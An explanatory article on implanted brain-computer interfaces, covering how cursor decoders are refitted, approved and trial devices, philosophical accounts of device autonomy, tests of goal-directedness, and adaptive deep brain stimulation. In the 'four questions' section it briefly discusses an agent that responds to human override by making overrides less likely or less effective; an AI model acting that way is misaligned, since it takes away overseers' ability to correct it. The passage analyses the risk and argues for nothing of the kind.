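# Could an implanted brain-computer interface become autonomous?

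## How an implanted brain-computer interface works and why its decoder is refitted

An implanted brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device with electrodes in or on the brain that turns neural activity into commands for a machine, delivers electrical stimulation, or does both. People who cannot move or speak use these devices to steer a cursor or produce words. The software that interprets the recordings often keeps changing after surgery because the recorded signals change too, so after some months a patient's device may differ from the one a regulator approved. Whether it could come to act toward goals that neither its designers nor its user gave it depends on what exactly changes. In the best-studied case, the part that changes is a table of a few hundred numbers.

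### From electrode to output

Neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement, still fire when a paralysed person tries to move a hand. Electrodes there pick up the resulting voltages. *Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Sorrell, Rule and O'Leary, 2021) sorts these voltages into brief spikes from single neurons, the mixed spiking of several nearby neurons, and slower waves from large populations of neurons. Electrode arrays that penetrate the tissue record all three, but grids on the surface can't pick up single neurons.

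A processor reduces the voltages to a few features, typically the rate of spikes at each electrode. The decoder is the software that converts these features into a command, which may move a cursor, drive a synthetic voice or drive a stimulator. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) describes a "digital bridge" that decodes activity in the motor cortex and stimulates the spinal cord accordingly. A man with chronic tetraplegia used it to stand, walk and climb stairs.

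The user watches what the device does and corrects it, so the device's output changes the brain activity that the device records next. Engineers call this a closed loop. Sorrell and colleagues point out that this loop is odd because engineers normally design a controller for an existing machine, whereas here the controller is an existing brain and they can design only the machine and the link between the two.

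Only part of an implanted brain-computer interface sits in the head. New Atlas' *Speech-restoring brain chip gets FDA approval for human trial* describes the Connexus implant from the Texas company Paradromics, in which a module 7.5 mm wide carries more than 400 electrodes 1.5 mm into the brain and a cable under the skin connects it to a transceiver in the chest. Outside the body, a second transceiver worn by the patient powers the implant by induction and receives its data over an optical link, and a small computer turns the data into words. The Chinese implant NEO is divided in a similar way. Arora's *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) describes eight sensors on the dura, the membrane around the brain, that send their signals to a connected computer, which translates them into commands. When the decoder runs on an outside computer, changing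 it requires no surgery.

That division may shift. Electrodes produce raw data faster than a wireless link can safely carry them, as Mavrych and colleagues note, so the implant has to do at least some compression and feature extraction.

Some brain implants record neural activity, some stimulate the brain, and some do both. Cursor and speech implants only record. Conventional deep brain stimulation, used to treat Parkinson's disease and other conditions, sends continuous pulses with fixed settings to a target deep in the brain, regardless of the patient's state. A bidirectional interface records and stimulates, for instance by decoding movement from the motor cortex while stimulating the neighbouring sensory cortex to give the user a feeling of touch. Some newer stimulators also record, and adjust their pulses to what they measure (adaptive stimulation). The difference matters for the worry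 about errant devices because a stimulator acts on brain tissue directly, while a device that only records can affect its user's brain only through what the user sees and hears. Decoder refitting concerns the recording function.

### A simple velocity decoder

The standard example is a decoder that moves a cursor:

v(t) = A v(t−1) + W y(t)

Here t counts time steps, commonly 20 milliseconds long. The output v(t) is the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity at step t, and v(t−1) is its velocity one step earlier. The input y(t) is a list of each electrode's firing rate minus that electrode's average. W is a table of weights with two rows and one column per electrode. Each weight sets how strongly activity at one electrode pushes the cursor along one axis. A sets how much of the previous velocity carries over, which keeps the cursor from jittering.

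Most of the figures that follow come from recordings of a participant known as T5. He had 192 electrodes, so his W had 384 entries. Wilson, Stein and colleagues used a carry-over of A = 0.94 in their simulations for *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*. At that value, a burst of neural activity loses half its influence on the cursor after about 11 steps, or just over a fifth of a second.

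Sorrell and colleagues give two reasons why a weighted sum is enough. In a fixed, repeated task, the firing rates of single cells correlate with simple quantities such as velocity in some direction. The neural code is also redundant. Many cells carry overlapping information, so many different tables W work about equally well.

To find W, researchers need examples of intended movement. A person with paralysis cannot supply real movements, so a target appears on the screen and the person attempts, or imagines, moving towards it. The researchers know where the target is and where the cursor is, and they take the difference between the two positions, d(t), as what the person intended at that moment. They then choose the W that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

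E(W) = Σ ‖ d(t) − W y(t) ‖²

The sum runs over all the recorded time steps, and the double bars denote the length of the error. The problem has an exact solution, W = (Σ d yᵀ)(Σ y yᵀ)⁻¹. The first bracket measures how activity at each electrode varies with the intended direction, and the second corrects for electrodes that carry the same information. Wilson and colleagues leave the carry-over A out of this fit and set the cursor's overall speed separately.

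The objective of a learning procedure is the quantity it is designed to raise or lower. Here it is E(W), the squared pointing error, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the user wants, such as opening an email. Even in a simple pointing task, reducing this error can fail to give the user the best control. Sorrell and colleagues reproduce a simulation by Willett and colleagues of a person reaching for targets on a screen. The mean movement took 9.17 seconds with a decoder fitted beforehand, 6.39 seconds after refitting on data from live use, and 4.89 seconds with the settings that were best for control. Refitting did not find those settings because how well a person can steer depends on the decoder's speed and smoothing as well as its accuracy, and the fit does not optimise speed and smoothing for the user.

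### Why the recorded signals drift

Suppose one electrode records 30 spikes a second on average, 40 when the user intends to go right and 20 when the user intends to go left. The decoder subtracts the average and multiplies by a weight of 0.5, which gives +5 for right and −5 for left. If the average later rises to 40 and the decoder still subtracts 30, the cursor drifts right at 5 units when the user intends no movement. Subtracting the new average fixes this. But if the electrode shifts slightly and ends up next to a neuron that fires for upward movement, subtracting a new average doesn't help, because the weight itself is wrong.

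Wilson and colleagues measured both effects in 73 sessions with T5 over five years. For the first, they divided the constant false push by the push T5 produced when he was trying his hardest. At a ratio of 1, his full effort would only just cancel the error. The ratio averaged 0.24 in fresh data from the same session, but after one to two weeks the median was about 0.79, which they consider high enough to make control almost impossible. For the second effect, they measured the angle between sets of weights fitted on different days, where 90 degrees means the two sets have nothing in common. Two fits from the same session already differed by about 41 degrees, presumably because any single fit is noisy. With one to two weeks between sessions, the angle was 71 degrees, and the share of the intended movement that the decoder could account for fell from 0.39 to 0.21.

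Decoders need refitting partly because electrodes move, tissue grows around them, and the hardware ages. The brain also changes. Sorrell and colleagues review experiments in which neurons changed their roles over days and weeks although the animal's behaviour stayed the same, so even a perfectly stable electrode might eventually need a new decoder. Most of this evidence comes from the parietal cortex and the hippocampus, and the motor cortex may change more slowly.

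Signals may not drift as fast in a typical user as they did in T5. One analysis of monkey recordings found that fixed decoders kept working for hundreds of days. Wilson and colleagues concede that T5 may be unusually unstable, but they also cite studies of other people in whom the number of stable electrodes fell quickly.

### Refitting with instructions and without them

The obvious remedy is to repeat the calibration. The user again follows a series of instructed targets, so the researchers know d(t), and the least-squares fit gives a new W. This is called supervised recalibration. It works well, but it takes up time in which the user could be using the interface for something else, such as writing an email. Physics World reported on a man with electrodes on the surface of his brain whose decoder the researchers reset each day. He imagined moving his neck and right wrist while the algorithm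 adjusted. It could take him hours to master the cursor, and on some days he never did.

The alternative is to let the user operate the computer normally and work out afterwards where they were trying to move the cursor. An older method treats the location of each click as the probable target and uses the seconds before the click as labelled examples. Wilson and colleagues' method, probabilistic retrospective inference of targets (PRI-T), uses the cursor's whole path.

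1. Divide the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 squares, any of which could be the target.
2. Assume that the target hardly ever changes from one 20-millisecond step to the next (it stays put with probability 0.999) and that, when it changes, every other square is equally likely.
3. Assume that the cursor tends to travel towards the target, with more scatter in its direction when it is close.
4. Compute the sequence of targets that best explains the path the cursor took, and the probability of the likeliest target at each moment.
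5. Refit W by least squares on these inferred targets, giving more weight to the moments at which the probability was high.

The procedure lowers nearly the same error as above, Σ c(t) ‖ d̂(t) − W y(t) ‖², where d̂(t) is the inferred direction and c(t) is the square of that probability. The labels, which an experimenter used to supply, now come from the decoder's own output and some assumptions about how people use a cursor.

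A poor decoder produces poor labels, and refitting it on those labels could make it worse. Wilson and colleagues found this kind of failure when they worked from stored recordings, where PRI-T and two rival methods all failed once the neural tuning had rotated by roughly 90 degrees. But in simulated live use, starting from decoders that were already at least 70 degrees off, PRI-T reduced the error far below its starting level when it had enough data. A rival method, which statistically aligns new recordings with old ones and uses no targets, could at best avoid adding new errors.

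They attribute this to the closed loop, in which a live user sees the cursor going astray and pulls it back. The resulting path reveals more about the real target than the raw decoder output would. The user's corrections therefore keep self-labelling accurate, but only while the user has enough control left to reach the target. The simulated user also always corrected sensibly, which a tired or distracted person may not.

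### A month without instructed trials

The test in a person ran for 28 days. The participant, T5, was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury high in the neck and two 96-electrode arrays in the hand area of his motor cortex. On the first day the researchers fitted a decoder in the usual supervised way. In sessions on days 5, 7, 12, 14 and 28 he steered a cursor to targets at random positions, and PRI-T refitted the weights after each block of trials without information about where the targets had been. For comparison he also used a decoder with fixed weights, corrected only for changes in the averages, and another maintained by the alignment method.

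PRI-T did consistently better than both, and its lead was largest when T5's neural activity had moved furthest from that of the first day. During the second week, the researchers also tested the decoders on blocks in which T5 was not steering. The correlation between the decoder's output and the true direction was on average 0.14 higher for PRI-T than for the alignment method, an improvement of 81%. The last session was a weaker test because T5's activity had apparently drifted part of the way back, and the fixed decoder had improved from 6.83 seconds per target on day 14 to 3.61 on day 28.

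Longer periods have been tested only in simulations. After 60 simulated days, a decoder that was never refitted took 9.57 seconds per target, compared with 1.54 seconds for one with daily supervised refitting and 1.50 seconds for PRI-T. The difference between PRI-T and supervised refitting was not statistically significant.

Selecting targets on a screen is very different from everyday computer use, so Wilson and colleagues also studied a second participant, T11, a 37-year-old man who had used his implant for email, web browsing and e-books. They fitted decoders to recordings of this ordinary use and tested them on separate recordings with known targets. PRI-T generally needed less data than the click-based method. Its performance approached that of a supervised decoder as the data grew, but did not match it. Giving more weight to confident labels had improved results for T5 but worsened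 them for T11. T11 never used any of these decoders himself, so this part of the study cannot show how he would have reacted to them.

This one-month study of one man doing one laboratory task is good evidence that a decoder in a living person can be refitted repeatedly, without anyone supplying the right answers, and remain usable. It provides little support for a claim about long-term use.

### What an update changes

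Replacing W outright after every block is risky if one block happened to go badly. A common precaution is to blend the old weights with the new fit:

W_new = a W_old + (1 − a) W_fit

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old table is kept. *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation on Intermediate Time-Scales Facilitates Rapid BMI Performance Improvements* (2012) introduced an algorithm of this type, SmoothBatch, which updated one monkey's decoder every one to two minutes.

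Take a = 0.8 and a single weight that starts at 0.50, while every new fit gives 0.30. The first update yields 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46, and the second about 0.43. After n updates the original value contributes a share of aⁿ. For ten updates that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the weight stands at roughly 0.32. At the pace of SmoothBatch, ten updates take between ten and twenty minutes. If a clinic refitted the decoder once a day, they would take ten days. In either case about 89% of the table now derives from data that did not exist when somebody first calibrated the device. (The weights need not have moved far, of course. If every new fit had also given 0.50, nothing would have changed.)

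Refitting changes the values in the table, perhaps almost completely, but each refit lowers the same pointing error as the one before, because the formula for that error is part of the program and the update has no access to it. The kind of output also stays the same. W has two rows before and after the update, and they always produce a horizontal and a vertical velocity. No values of W can turn a velocity into a keystroke or make the next fit lower a different error.

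This can still go wrong. A user who lets the cursor wander while thinking is also generating labels, and the fit will treat some of them as intentions. The user's brain also learns at the same time as the decoder (co-adaptation), which makes the outcome harder to predict. In a decoder of this kind, bad labels make the cursor go where the user does not want it to go. That malfunction could be serious for someone with no other way to communicate, but it is far from a device having a goal of its own.

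Speech decoders are much larger, so a table of 384 numbers does not represent them well. Mavrych and colleagues report that a decoder sustained 97.5% word accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words for more than eight months in one participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Even so, its designers chose the kind of output it produces, which is text or sound.

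### Approved devices and devices in trials

Whether any implanted BCI has been approved depends on whether stimulators count as BCIs. Stimulators have been in routine use for years. Mavrych and colleagues list approved uses of deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, dystonia, drug-resistant epilepsy, and treatment-resistant obsessive-compulsive disorder. Implants that decode intended movement or speech have a far shorter history. In *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, Dohle, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found 80 people worldwide who had ever had one, 23 of them known only from unpublished sources such as conference talks and press releases. They wrote that no such device had regulatory approval for clinical use.

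That changed in March 2026, when China's regulator approved NEO. The device lets people control an air-driven glove and is for those aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp because of a spinal cord injury in the neck, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, which relays the Xinhua news agency. The approval followed 36 implantations. All the patients reportedly improved in grasping to some degree, but the report gives no figures for the improvement. *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that a second Chinese device, from the Shanghai company NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review in July 2026, when the company was still planning multi-centre trials.

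The United States has nothing equivalent on the market. In 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7, a thin film of electrodes for the brain's surface, but only for implantation of up to 30 days, which requires much less evidence than a permanent implant would. Elon Musk's Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA had permitted its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test of safety and effectiveness, in people with ALS. TechRadar's *Neuralink just got FDA approval to a launch a trial* points out that permission to run such a trial does not mean that doctors can prescribe the implant. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far. Paradromics is at an earlier stage, with a feasibility trial that starts with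 two people. Surgeons in Michigan implanted its device in a woman with motor neurone disease in June 2026, and Antena 3's *Paradromics, rivalul Neuralink, a implantat pentru prima oară un cip* reports that the company will follow her for six years.

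## What it means to call a device autonomous

A cursor decoder that refits itself during ordinary use is already autonomous in one everyday sense, because nobody approves each change. In their review of 42 articles, *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017) noted that ethicists use "autonomy" for a person's capacity for self-determination, whereas engineers and neuroscientists use it differently. If a doctor says that a new implant "increases autonomy", she may mean that a paralysed man can speak for himself again or that the implant now does more without his approval, and both could be true of the same device.

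Personal autonomy is the user's capacity to govern their own actions. System autonomy is the degree to which the device selects actions or goals without a human deciding each time. Increasing system autonomy may raise or lower the user's personal autonomy, and the early literature was mostly about which would happen.

### How the worry developed

Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, tried to define autonomy for both people and machines. They began by requiring that an autonomous agent interact with objects or other agents, have reliable ways of making decisions, originate particular actions, and act in accordance with its beliefs. But they also wanted to ascribe some autonomy to patients in a minimally conscious state, who may be unable to originate any action. They therefore tied personal autonomy to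 the person's experience that motive and action match.

It is easier to imagine a machine that interacts, decides and originates actions than one that has beliefs. Kellmeyer and colleagues agree that it stretches the word to say a thermostat "believes" the room is too hot when it turns on the air conditioning. They find it more plausible to attribute beliefs to a system that learns and that its own engineers cannot fully predict, and they treat this unpredictability as a mark of system autonomy. For example, an implant that detects an epileptic seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it has no autonomy if an engineer has fixed its response to every pattern of activity, but it has some if a learning algorithm draws its own inferences from the recordings and stimulates accordingly.

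Unpredictability is a poor measure of what people fear. A stimulator with a loose wire is unpredictable. Nobody can predict the weights of a self-refitting cursor decoder a month ahead, so by this criterion the decoder is slightly autonomous, even though it can only move a cursor. Someone playing a strong chess program cannot predict its next move but can be fairly sure of losing. For safety, predicting the outcome matters more than predicting each step.

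Kellmeyer and colleagues judged that the system autonomy of the BCIs then available strengthened personal autonomy. For example, a person with ALS who can no longer move even her eyes might be able to take part in decisions about her own care by using a spelling device, including one whose learning algorithm selects some of the letters. Giving her the final say over the text would limit the damage from wrong guesses. If one of these BCIs malfunctioned, the likely result was a spelling error or, with a robotic arm, a spilled drink.

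That judgement has limits, some of which Kellmeyer and colleagues state. Most BCIs in 2016 recorded from outside the skull, very few people had taken part in trials of implanted closed-loop devices, and there was little evidence about how such devices affected users' sense of control. Kellmeyer and colleagues expected the risk to grow if people used BCIs to control large mobile robots, and they feared that a patient's autonomy might shrink as the machine's grew. Their judgement is reasonable for a speller in 2016, but we can't assume it holds for an adaptive stimulator ten years later.

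Other ethicists worried about whether an action is still the user's own when a device helps produce it. Burwell and colleagues describe the philosopher Walter Glannon's doubt that an action produced mostly by a device can count as the person's own. They also cite experiments by Vlek and colleagues in which BCI users wrongly claimed to have caused an action. Another concern was that a BCI might carry out a passing thought that the user would normally have held back. Several authors replied that the device gives back some of the autonomy that the disease takes from the patient.

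In *The Interplay of Computing, Ethics, and Policy in Brain-Computer Interface Design*, the Yale computer scientists Ugur, Pothukuchi and Bhattacharjee (2024) ask whether a BCI should be allowed to act on its own. They describe the autonomy of the device itself as "under exploration" and give two examples. A BCI might detect that its user intends to do something malicious, and it is unclear whether it should log this, report it or ignore it. It might also detect a dangerous illness that it was never meant to treat, and alerting a doctor could save the user's life. They don't say what the device should do in either case. They design processors, and they argue that the hardware must support any such behaviour, so engineers and regulators have to discuss it before anyone builds the chip.

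The example of malicious intent is speculative, and Ugur and colleagues support it only by citing a paper about sharing medical data. In both examples, a person would presumably have decided that the device should report such things. The user might object strongly to being reported, but the device would be following its designers' instructions. A device that pursued something its designers had never intended would be a different problem, and neither Ugur and colleagues nor Kellmeyer and colleagues give an account of it.

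### Operational, strategic and moral autonomy

Richter (2026) argues in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that ethicists too often measure every case against full, reflective self-government, although people do most things without it. He borrows a three-level scheme from the philosopher Christoph Hubig.

- Operational autonomy is freedom to select the means to an objective that someone else has set. Driver-assistance systems in cars have it, and Richter says that a cardiac pacemaker does too.
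- Strategic autonomy is freedom to select or rank objectives within a framework that someone else has set. A self-driving car with a given destination may take a detour because there is traffic on the shorter route.
- Moral autonomy means acting on a principle because one recognises it as a reason. It is supposed to ground responsibility.

The line between means and ends is less firm than the scheme suggests. If the objective is to arrive as early as possible, a detour is simply a means. The car chooses between ends only if it has to trade off an early arrival against, say, a short drive. Richter's medical cases raise the same difficulty. One concerns Cora, a fictional woman taken from earlier work by Schönau and colleagues, whose depression is treated by a brain stimulator that adjusts itself to her brain activity. She is strangely cheerful at a funeral because the stimulator cannot detect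 that sadness is appropriate there. Richter concludes that it is making strategic decisions in her life without the context it would need. But one could also describe the same device as having a single fixed objective, to suppress a pattern of activity associated with depression, and selecting only the moment and the dose.

Richter's disagreement with Kellmeyer and colleagues over the speller involves a similar ambiguity. They call the arrangement "shared autonomy". Richter objects that the software only reacts to the patient's input and makes no decisions, since otherwise it would be choosing the letters. In their example, though, the algorithm does choose some of the letters. More accurately, the patient decides what to write and the software has some freedom in how it gets written. That is operational autonomy, so Richter's classification is right even if his reason for it is wrong.

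Richter holds that machines can reach the operational and strategic levels but never the moral one. His argument starts from dispositions, such as that of sugar to dissolve in water or of iron to rust. A disposition is what a thing would do under certain conditions. In his view, everything a device does is of this kind, however complicated the conditions and whether programmers wrote the behaviour or the device learned it. One can always describe it in sentences such as "if the system had chosen this means, that output would have followed".

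Moral autonomy requires a different vocabulary of commitment, entitlement and responsibility. If a woman promises to visit a friend on Tuesday but stays at home, a complete account of what she would do in every possible situation would still leave out that she owed her friend a visit. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Richter argues that one cannot reduce what people ought to do to what they would do. He adds that people become morally autonomous by recognising one another as bound by reasons. A device may track its user in great detail, but that relation is not mutual. A machine also cannot refuse to act because it wants something else.

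One objection to Richter is that human behaviour also depends on dispositions, those of neurons, so if a dispositional basis ruled out commitments, nobody would have any. Richter can answer that persons have commitments because others recognise them, whatever their brains are made of. But this answer weakens his conclusion about machines. He says himself that no list of properties makes a being autonomous, so it is hard to see how he can know from the construction of machines that none could ever take part in mutual recognition. He asserts that machines cannot recognise themselves as persons, but does not show why this must always be so. His argument works well enough for present implants, since nobody thinks that a cursor decoder has commitments, but it is weak as a proof about all possible machines.

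The dispute hardly matters for patient safety, because a device can do harm without moral standing or even strategic autonomy. Implantable defibrillators, which select no ends, monitor the heart and deliver a shock when they detect a dangerous rhythm. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite observational studies in which up to 13% of patients received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm had misclassified their heartbeat. A brain stimulator that ranked ends, for instance by putting suppressing symptoms above keeping the user alert, could do harm for longer before anyone noticed, because its effects might look like a change of mood.

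Richter could accept all this, because his claim is about responsibility. He says it must remain with patients, clinicians, researchers and developers, and he permits strategic autonomy only under conditions that protect the patient. Kellmeyer and colleagues also leave open who is accountable when such a device fails. But Richter's claim should not reassure us, because we cannot predict what a device will do from the fact that it cannot be blamed.

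His scheme also has no category for the device that people worry about most, one that would pursue an end outside its framework without recognising any reasons. By definition, a strategically autonomous system selects objectives within a framework that someone else has set, and a morally autonomous system acts on reasons it recognises. To discuss a device that fits neither definition, we need a way to tell whether a system has an end at all.

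### Autonomy without a goal

Computer scientists have long distinguished between running without help, as a wall clock does, and pursuing goals. *Active Inference* (2026) summarises an influential definition of a software agent by Wooldridge and Jennings, which lists autonomy, meaning "independence of execution", separately from the ability to pursue goals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) instead uses autonomy to mean freedom from outside control together with the generation of one's own goals and means. A reader with this second definition in mind will take "autonomous implant" to mean an implant with its own goals, even if the engineer who used the phrase meant only that it runs unattended.

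Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to steer towards a particular outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that reliably reaches checkmate whatever its opponent does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, a practical rule he called the intentional stance.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this rule into a number. They imagine a mouse in the middle of a short corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. One can predict its choices by assuming that it moves at random, or by assuming that it seeks cheese with a certain level of skill. The measure compares the average logarithm of the probability that each assumption gave to what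 the mouse actually did:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. A system scores 0 for any outcome that it cannot affect.

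On this measure, an ordinary cursor decoder should score as somewhat goal-directed, because assuming that its output aims at the target is a good way to predict where the cursor will go. But the aim comes from the user, whose brain activity the decoder converts, and we can't determine this from how well the assumption predicts the cursor's movement.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises more general objections. One is that behaviour is usually consistent with more than one goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and its path through the corridor fits all three. The cursor's path also fits "reach the target" and "reduce the pointing error" equally well. Another objection is that the usual formal models contain a single agent in an environment that does not react to it strategically. If two mice watch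 and respond to each other, the calculation quickly becomes impractical. This objection is relevant to an implanted BCI, which always has a user who responds to it.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure shows only how well a model fits a system. They are right that a single number will not establish a device's real goal, but two descriptions that fit equally well today may predict different behaviour after something changes. For example, a mouse that comes for cheese may be seeking cheese in particular or may simply be hungry. If someone replaces the cheese with a different food, a mouse that was simply hungry will still come. That kind of experiment is also possible with a medical device.

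### A test that changes the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...". A policy is a rule for which action to take in which situation. A firm that sets prices for profit fits this definition because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, since it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

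Their worked example is again a mouse, this time on ice between two squares. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right leads to cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. Suppose experimenters then put the cheese on the right only one time in ten and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now leads to cheese with probability 0.70, and choosing right with probability 0.30. A mouse that was choosing right because of the cheese will start choosing left. If it keeps choosing right, it was doing so for some other reason or for no reason.

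Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues think that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

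A simple pacemaker with fixed settings gives the same result. It sends a pulse when the heart fails to beat in time. If the pulses began to suppress heartbeats, the pacemaker would keep sending them. Its engineers and the cardiologist who programs it are the ones who aim to keep the patient alive, and they would respond to the change.

For a cursor decoder with fixed weights, the equivalent change is to mirror the screen, so that a command to go right moves the cursor left. The user may well learn to compensate by trying to move the other way, but the decoder's weights stay the same, so the user, not the decoder, has passed the test.

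Continued training complicates the question. Kenton and colleagues consider reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. They count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the policy it produces, because the policy stops changing when training ends. A decoder that was still rewarded for bringing the cursor to the target would adapt to the mirrored screen after enough attempts.

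The least-squares refitting described earlier would not adapt to the mirrored screen. Suppose a target appears on the right of that screen during a supervised recalibration. The user tries to move right, and the researchers record "right" as the correct direction for that brain activity. The fit returns the same table, and the cursor goes left again. The table would change only if the researchers changed the scoring, for instance by recording "left" as the correct direction for the same activity. The fitting process therefore passes the test for the pointing error it computes but fails it for where the cursor ends up. Self-labelling methods such as PRI-T are harder to classify, because they infer the target from the cursor's path and the mirror alters that path. In every case, the table of weights fails the test between refits.

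Whether a device counts as autonomous evidently depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a model includes and how finely it divides them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a rival definition of an agent that considers only the machine as it stands, not how it was created. For an implant, the sensible boundary depends on how people use it. A boundary around the decoder's weights is enough if the clinic never changes the decoder after installing it, but if the decoder refits itself every night, the boundary should also include the refitting process, which a single inspection of the weights would miss.

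Even with fixed weights, a large network that keeps a memory of recent events might adapt its policy to new consequences while it is running. Whether a decoder could acquire goals this way is a separate question that depends on how it was trained.

### Why none of this requires consciousness

Neither system autonomy nor goal-directedness requires a brain implant to be a second mind inside the skull. System autonomy depends on how often the device acts without a human decision, and goal-directedness depends on how it would behave if the consequences of its actions changed. The least-squares fit passes Kenton and colleagues' test for goal-directedness with respect to the pointing error, though nobody supposes that it feels anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* deliberately defines agency without reference to consciousness, emotions or human-like desires.

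Even describing a device as having "beliefs" implies very little about it. According to *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, one can consistently interpret a machine with no outputs as if it modelled its own influence on the world, although it has none. Consciousness doesn't imply an ability to act either, since a person with complete paralysis and no BCI may be fully conscious but unable to affect anything.

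Of the definitions discussed here, only Kellmeyer and colleagues' account of personal autonomy explicitly mentions experience, and it is about the patient. Much of the confusion probably arises because readers who know "autonomy" from medical ethics may assume that an autonomous machine has experiences too. The tests were not designed to show that a device lacks consciousness and cannot do so, but lacking consciousness would not make a dangerous device any safer.

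### Four questions to ask of a device

"Is it autonomous?" is too vague a question to answer for a particular implant. Four narrower ones are more useful.

1. **Does the device select means?** This is operational autonomy, and it is common. A speller that completes a word has it, and so does a stimulator that chooses the moment of a pulse.
2. **Does it select ends?** A device might rank several objectives that its designers gave it, which is strategic autonomy, or it might pursue one that nobody gave it. Since the same behaviour can often count as a choice of means or of ends, the answer should state which objective the designers set.
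3. **Does it pursue an outcome when circumstances change?** Here Kenton and colleagues' test applies, and one has to run it separately on the fixed software and on any process that keeps updating it.
4. **Does it work against correction?** Kenton and colleagues analyse a setting in which a human can override an agent's decisions, and find that the agent's best policy generally depends on how the overriding works. An agent might adapt by doing what the human would have wanted anyway, or by making an override less likely or less effective. Only the latter is resistance.

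## Devices that act without a command for each act

Stimulators are probably the brain implants that act most often without a command. Some people with Parkinson's disease have one that adjusts its current all day and while they sleep. It can only turn the current up or down between two limits. Software that assists a robotic arm or a speech decoder may act less often, but it selects things that matter more to the user, such as which object the arm picks up or which word the voice says.

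### Adaptive stimulation in Parkinson's disease

The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement. In Parkinson's disease, their neurons tend to fire together in a rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles per second, called the beta band. Medication and stimulation both weaken this rhythm, and its strength (beta power) rises and falls with the patient's symptoms. An adaptive stimulator uses beta power to estimate how much treatment the patient needs at that moment.

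*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how Medtronic's Percept stimulator does this. Its slower mode, which has two thresholds, works as follows.

1. A clinician finds the frequency at which the patient's rhythm is strongest, anywhere from 8 to 30 cycles per second. From then on the device measures the power in a narrow band around that frequency.
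2. The clinician sets two limits on the current. The upper limit is the highest safe current that controls the symptoms while the patient is off medication, with as few side effects as possible. The lower limit is the smallest current that still controls them when the medication is working.
3. With the patient off medication, the clinician records the rhythm for 30 seconds at each limit. The average power at the lower current becomes the upper threshold, and the average at the higher current becomes the lower threshold.
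4. In daily use, the device raises the current when the power stays above the upper threshold for a second or two, lowers it when the power falls below the lower threshold, and otherwise leaves it alone.

Suppose the limits are 2 and 3 milliamps, and the rhythm's power averages 100 units at 2 milliamps and 60 at 3. The device raises the current when the power is above 100, lowers it when the power is below 60, and otherwise holds it steady. Before the patient's first pill of the day, the power is 120, so the current rises, taking two and a half minutes to go from 2 to 3 milliamps at the default speed. Once the pill takes effect, the power drops to 50 and the current falls back over five minutes. The faster mode has a single threshold and moves the current from one limit to the other in a quarter of a second, to interrupt bursts of the rhythm that last more than half a second.

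This is a very narrow kind of operational autonomy. The clinician sets the objective and the permitted means, and the device controls only the timing and dose. It doesn't learn, because the thresholds stay the same until a clinician changes them. Like a thermostat, it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test for goal-directedness. If more current strengthened the rhythm in one patient, the device would keep increasing the current until it reached the upper limit, and stay there.

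The upper limit is the main safeguard, because the worst the rule can do is hold the patient at a current that a clinician has judged safe. However, the clinician made that judgement when the patient was off medication, and the same current combined with a full dose may cause involuntary movements. The lower limit also matters, because in earlier studies the current could fall to zero, and Stanslaski and colleagues note that in at least one of them this occasionally brought the symptoms back.

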